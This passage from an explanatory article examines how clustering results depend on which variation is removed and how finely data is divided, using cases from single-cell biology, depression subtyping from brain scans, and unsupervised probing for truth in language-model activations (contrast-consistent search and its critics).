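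A more detailed instruction can remove some of this ambiguity. Kwon and colleagues suggest adding rules, for example that sparrows, eagles and owls should share a cluster, or that animals should be grouped by habitat. For a boundary such as the one between red and burgundy, labelling a few pictures may be easier than writing a definition.

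## Cases from cell biology, psychiatry and language models

Researchers often cluster new data hoping to find particular kinds of groups, such as cell types or forms of an illness, but have no labels to check the results against. In cell biology, psychiatry and the study of language models, their conclusions have depended on which variation they removed, how finely they divided the data and whether they tested if the data had clusters at all.

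### Cell types and the cell cycle

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures gene activity in thousands of individual cells by counting the RNA molecules each gene has produced. Biologists cluster the cells to find cell types, but cell type is only one way the cells differ. Dividing cells use different genes from resting ones, cells vary between donors, and batches of similar cells can differ because a laboratory processed them on different days.

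A cancer study, *H3K18 lactylation in cancer-associated fibroblasts drives malignant pleural effusion progression*, followed a common procedure, which works roughly as follows.

1. Scale each cell's counts to a total of 10,000, so that cells do not differ merely because the machine captured more RNA from some of them.
2. Keep the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells.
3. Compute 30 principal components, which are the directions along which the cells vary most.
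4. Link each cell to its nearest neighbours on these 30 numbers, and look for groups of cells with many links among themselves.
5. List the "marker genes" that are more active in each cluster than in the other cells. Biologists use these to name the cell type.

Steps 2 and 3 keep whatever varies most, which may be the cell cycle (the sequence in which a cell grows, copies its DNA and divides). In 2015, Florian Buettner and colleagues studied immune cells as they developed into T helper 2 cells. After removing the variation due to the cell cycle, they found groups of cells at different stages of development that they could not otherwise detect.

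A simple way to remove the effect of the cell cycle is to score each cell on genes known to be active during DNA copying and division, then use the scores to predict the activity of every other gene. If the prediction for a gene is 5 and the cell's actual value is 7, the analyst keeps the difference, 2, and clusters the cells by these differences. To correct for differences between batches, many programs match similar cells across batches and shift one batch to overlap the other.

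Both corrections can remove too much. If one laboratory handled all the patients and another all the healthy donors, a batch correction may erase the effects of the disease. In developing blood, stem cells may divide while mature cells rest, so correcting for the cell cycle also removes part of the difference between cell types. For such tissue, the developers of Seurat, a popular software package for this work, suggest removing differences between the phases of dividing cells but keeping the difference between dividing and resting cells.

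### The resolution parameter

Step 4 usually maximises a score called modularity,

(share of links inside clusters) − γ × (share expected by chance),

where γ is the resolution, a number that the user sets. The expected share is the sum, over clusters, of the squared fraction of all link ends that belong to the cluster. Suppose a sample has four equal groups: resting T cells, dividing T cells, resting B cells and dividing B cells. Of its 2,000 links, 1,500 lie within these groups, 400 join groups of the same type and 100 join groups in the same phase.

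| Clusters | Links inside | Expected share | Score, γ = 0.05 | Score, γ = 0.5 | Score, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 100% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two, by type | 95% | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Two, by phase | 80% | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Four | 75% | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Raising the resolution changes the best clustering from one cluster to two and then to four, but grouping cells by phase never scores higher than grouping them by type. The choice of genes and the corrections determine the links between cells, and therefore which facet the clusters follow, before the user sets the resolution. If cell-cycle genes had dominated the distances, the 400 and the 100 would have been swapped, and the two-cluster answer would have separated the cells by phase.

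The tutorial *Accelerating Single-Cell Sequencing Data Analysis with SciDAP* tells readers to set the resolution to 0.5 and says the resulting clusters usually resemble cell types or stages of development. *scClustViz*, which describes a tool for comparing such clusterings, warns that this setting strongly affects the interpretation because a poor choice can hide a rare cell type.

Too high a resolution splits a uniform population, and marker genes do not reveal the mistake. Suppose the measured activity of one gene follows a single bell curve across 1,000 identical cells, and the cells are split at the average. The averages of the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test gives a value of about 42, when 2 is normally enough for significance. The test is misleading because the groups were defined using the same measurements it compares.

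Isabella Grabski, Kelly Street and Rafael Irizarry published a better test in 2023. It fits a statistical model of a single population to the cells, simulates new cells from the model, clusters them the same way, and checks whether the real clusters are more distinct than the simulated ones. If they are not, the clusters should be merged. In published atlases of the human lung and the mouse cerebellum, the test found several cases of over-clustering while recovering cell types that experiments had confirmed. Its results depend on how well the model describes a single population. The test also cannot determine which facet to use, because a split between resting and dividing cells may pass as easily as one between T cells and B cells.

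### Four subtypes of depression

Doctors diagnose depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients may have only one symptom in common. Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, looked for subtypes in brain scans instead. They used functional MRI on resting patients to measure how closely activity in each pair of 258 brain regions rose and fell together, which gave about 33,000 numbers per patient.

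Clustering these numbers directly could have produced the wrong facet. The *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* explains that age, sex or brain size might overshadow any differences due to depression. Drysdale and colleagues therefore selected the connections most related to symptoms and applied canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the brain measurements and a weighted sum of the symptom scores that correlate as strongly as possible, then looks for further pairs. They kept two pairs, one linking brain connectivity to loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the other linking it to anxiety and insomnia.

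Each of 220 patients then had two brain scores, and hierarchical clustering on these scores gave four groups, or "biotypes", each containing between 20% and 34% of the patients. The biotypes also seemed to help predict response to treatment. Among 124 patients who received magnetic stimulation of the brain, symptoms fell by more than a quarter in 82.5% of biotype 1 and 61.0% of biotype 3, but in only 29.6% of biotype 4 and 25.0% of biotype 2. A classifier that used connectivity and biotype was 89.6% accurate at predicting who would respond, compared with 62.6% for one that used symptoms alone.

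Drysdale and colleagues called the four biotypes an initial solution and noted signs of further subtypes within them. They did not test whether the patients formed separate groups at all.

### A test against one continuous cloud

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues applied the procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. The first two correlations between brain connections and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97, but they fell to 0.07 and −0.07 in patients left out of the fitting. Each fit involved adjusting weights for 150 connections, which the researchers had already picked from more than 37,000 for their correlation with symptoms. With so much freedom and so few patients, a near-perfect correlation can easily arise by chance. When the researchers shuffled the symptoms among the patients and repeated the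 whole procedure, the first correlation was at least as high 64% of the time.

They then tested the clusters. Like Drysdale and colleagues, they chose the number of clusters with the Calinski–Harabasz index,

[B / (K − 1)] / [W / (n − K)],

where n is the number of patients, W is the sum of squared distances from patients to their cluster means, and B is the corresponding sum from the cluster means to the overall mean, counted once for each patient. The index peaked at three clusters, with a value of 109. To see whether 109 was high, Dinga and colleagues repeatedly drew 187 points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian, clustered them in the same way and recorded the best index. The p-value was 0.45, so a cloud with no clusters would often do as well. A second index gave a p-value of 0.19.

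The index can be high even when the data has no clusters. For 187 points in a round Gaussian cloud, cutting the cloud in half gives an index of about 86, while cutting it into three or four equal wedges gives about 107. An analyst who follows the index will therefore prefer three or four clusters to two, even though the cloud has none. Rotating the wedges doesn't change the expected index, so there are infinitely many equally good ways to cut the cloud.

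The toy blocks have several valid clusterings because they can form four separate clumps, and sorting them by colour or by shape divides them along the gaps between clumps. A round cloud has no gaps, and its rival partitions tie because none of them follows any structure in the data. Ties between partitions and differences between the groups that programs return are therefore not evidence that a dataset has several valid clusterings.

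The test's failure to rule out a single Gaussian cloud does not prove that there is only one, since two real groups can overlap too much for a sample of 187 patients to reveal them. Rejecting a Gaussian would not prove that there are clusters either, because a single lopsided cloud isn't Gaussian. The Dutch sample also differed from the original one in that it included people with only an anxiety disorder, and about 30% of its participants were not actively depressed when scanned. The result is strong evidence that the procedure can produce convincing clusters from data that has none, but weaker evidence about the original 220 patients.

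A doctor might still want to divide a continuous cloud into groups, since a constructive aim does not require natural gaps. The groups' different responses to magnetic stimulation could justify the division. Dinga and colleagues reply that the chance of a response probably changes gradually with the brain scores. With biotypes, a small change in a patient's scores could move the patient across a boundary and lower the predicted chance from 80% to 20%. Predicting directly from the scores would avoid this jump and keep more information.

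### Replies and other subtypes

Members of the original team responded to an early version of this criticism in *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018). They reanalyzed the data from the 220 patients and found that the correlations held in patients left out of the fitting. They agreed that the method overfits as the number of brain features grows, and reduced the overfitting by penalizing large weights. The results were also sensitive to data quality, scan processing and the mix of patients, which may explain part of the disagreement. These findings support a link between brain connectivity and symptoms, but such a link can exist without separate groups of patients.

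In a later, larger study, *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity*, Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues (2024) used 328 patients scanned at one site, including some from the original analysis. With the penalty, three brain–symptom pairs had correlations of 0.23 to 0.47 in held-out patients, far below 0.99 but clearly above chance. The team again obtained four subtypes, which differed in their response to magnetic stimulation.

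To test the clusters, Dunlop and colleagues shuffled the symptoms among the patients, recomputed the brain scores and clustered again. If the real data clustered better than the shuffled data, that would show that the clusters depend on the link between brain and symptoms. The patients could still form a single continuous distribution, the possibility Dinga and colleagues had asked about.

Other researchers have found different numbers of subtypes.

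- Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach*, found three. They studied 67 patients and 67 healthy people, using brain connectivity, questionnaires and other biological measurements, with an algorithm that can return several clusterings.
- *Two subtypes of major depressive disorder are identified* reports k-means clusters of 1,276 patients, based on how far their grey-matter volumes depart from those of healthy people.
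- HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, describes a study by Mingrui Xia and colleagues that found two subtypes in the resting brain scans of 1,148 patients.

These studies may have found different facets of depression, or they may have divided continuous variation at different points. To tell which, researchers would need to apply the methods to the same patients, compare the groups, and test each clustering against a model without clusters. *Parsing Clinical and Neurobiological Sources of Heterogeneity in Depression* (2025) offers some support for the first explanation. It reports subgroups of patients that only brain imaging could tell apart, and concludes that several brain profiles may lead to the same clinical picture.

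Another approach is to start with fewer measurements. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* describes biotypes based on a small number of brain measures chosen from theory. Patients with one biotype responded better than the others to the antidepressant venlafaxine, and patients with another responded better to a behavioural treatment. The researchers urge caution because this was the first demonstration of its kind. The older method of combining canonical correlation with hierarchical clustering is still in use, for example in *Machine learning framework for depression subtype grouping*, from 2026.

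### True and false statements inside a language model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. The answer may be false even when the activations contain the right information, for example because the model reproduces a common mistake. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find that information without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), splits questions into two groups, intended to be those whose answer is "Yes" and those whose answer is "No".

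1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Otherwise the last word would be the most obvious difference.
4. Train a probe, a weighted sum of the activations converted to a number between 0 and 1. It gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true.
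5. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and assign the question to one group if the result is above 0.5 and to the other if it is not.

Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything by adding 0.25 to the loss for each such answer. The loss does not determine which group is "Yes", so Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two possible accuracies.

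CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. This suggested that CCS could recover what a model had learned even when its output was wrong.

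### Arbitrary features and planted distractors

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of dividing questions in two can achieve the lowest possible loss, which is zero, so the loss does not single out truth. For example, questions can be divided by whether they contain an even number of letters, with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for even questions and the reverse for odd ones. The loss is then zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0.

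Other probes can match an imperfect one too, because replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value on any set of questions leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged. As with mutual information, the objective has many equally good solutions. The proofs don't show whether a linear probe can express a given division or whether training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

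They first added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. Without these words, CCS, k-means and a method based on the first principal component (PCA) all separated positive from negative reviews well. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. K-means and PCA separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed from one another only in their random starting points.

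This result is surprising because both texts in a pair contain the same added word. A signal for "Banana" alone would raise or lower p⁺ and p⁻ together, and the loss would penalise it. A linear probe can succeed only if the activations combine the added word with the answer, so that the pair differs in one direction for "Banana" and in the opposite direction for "Shed".

A more realistic prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random for each review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Plots of the activations showed two main groups split by Alice's opinion, each with subgroups split by the review's sentiment. Unlike the cloud of depression scores, these data have more than one real grouping, and the methods returned the more prominent one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be detecting whether Alice's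 stated opinion matches the answer at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

Alice's opinion could affect the probes even when the text did not state it. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers on companies while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. K-means and PCA mostly still gave the correct answers, so this distractor was weaker. Ordinary changes of wording also affected the probes, even when they did not change the facts. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally.

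### Attempts to repair the method

Burns had suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so a person could inspect them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs would be consistent in the way CCS requires.

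In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed removing the distractors first. Their method clusters the contrast pairs and subtracts the averages within each cluster. If the clusters follow "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the difference between them, much as a biologist removes the effect of the cell cycle from data. The method works only if the unwanted facet forms the clusters.

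*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the CCS loss with a linear problem that can be solved directly. This removes the dependence on random starting points, but there is still more than one direction to choose from. The paper also reproduces a finding that models encode truth together with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated).

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) look for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Their method beat CCS on school mathematics (77.0% against 67.0%), common misconceptions (90.9% against 63.0%) and the Alpaca dataset (68.0% against 53.0%). The gains are large, but the tests included no planted distractors.

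In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data with competing features, using the model Llama 3.1 8B. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, it fell by less than five points when the competing feature was extra punctuation, and by less than two when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that more salient features reduced accuracy more.

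They also used LIAR, a collection of political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method produced groups that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions combined many PCA probes. Training on a few easy, labelled questions alongside the unlabelled ones sometimes helped too, but neither approach worked reliably. The model is small by the standards of late 2026, so these effects may differ in size in current systems.

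Even CCS gets some guidance about which facet to find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that CCS needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. The contrast pairs restrict the method to features that differ between "Yes" and "No", which rules out many groupings, but truth, Alice's opinion and political leaning all remain possible.

### Real cases and constructed datasets

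Clevr-4 consists of rendered images, with the number of facets and the strength of each one's effect chosen in advance. It can show which facet a method clusters by, but not whether facets of similar strength compete in data that nobody designed for the purpose. They do in the T cell data, where the cell cycle hid the stages of development. Real cases also allow checks that do not depend on the clustering, which Clevr-4's rendered scenes do not. Biologists can isolate the cells in a cluster and test what they do, and doctors can see which patients recover.

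However, the causes of a result are harder to isolate in real data. Dinga and colleagues studied different patients from Drysdale and colleagues, used a different symptom questionnaire and processed the scans differently. Any of these could have contributed to the different results. Depression subtypes have no known correct labels, so researchers can't calculate how accurate a clustering is. Cases in which a clustering changed a conclusion are also more likely to be published than cases in which every reasonable method agreed, so published cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

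The language-model experiments fall between the two kinds of evidence. Farquhar and colleagues controlled the distractor precisely by ending prompts with "Banana" or "Shed", but real prompts rarely end that way. The LIAR dataset is closer to ordinary use because its political leanings come from real statements, and researchers can still score both facets.
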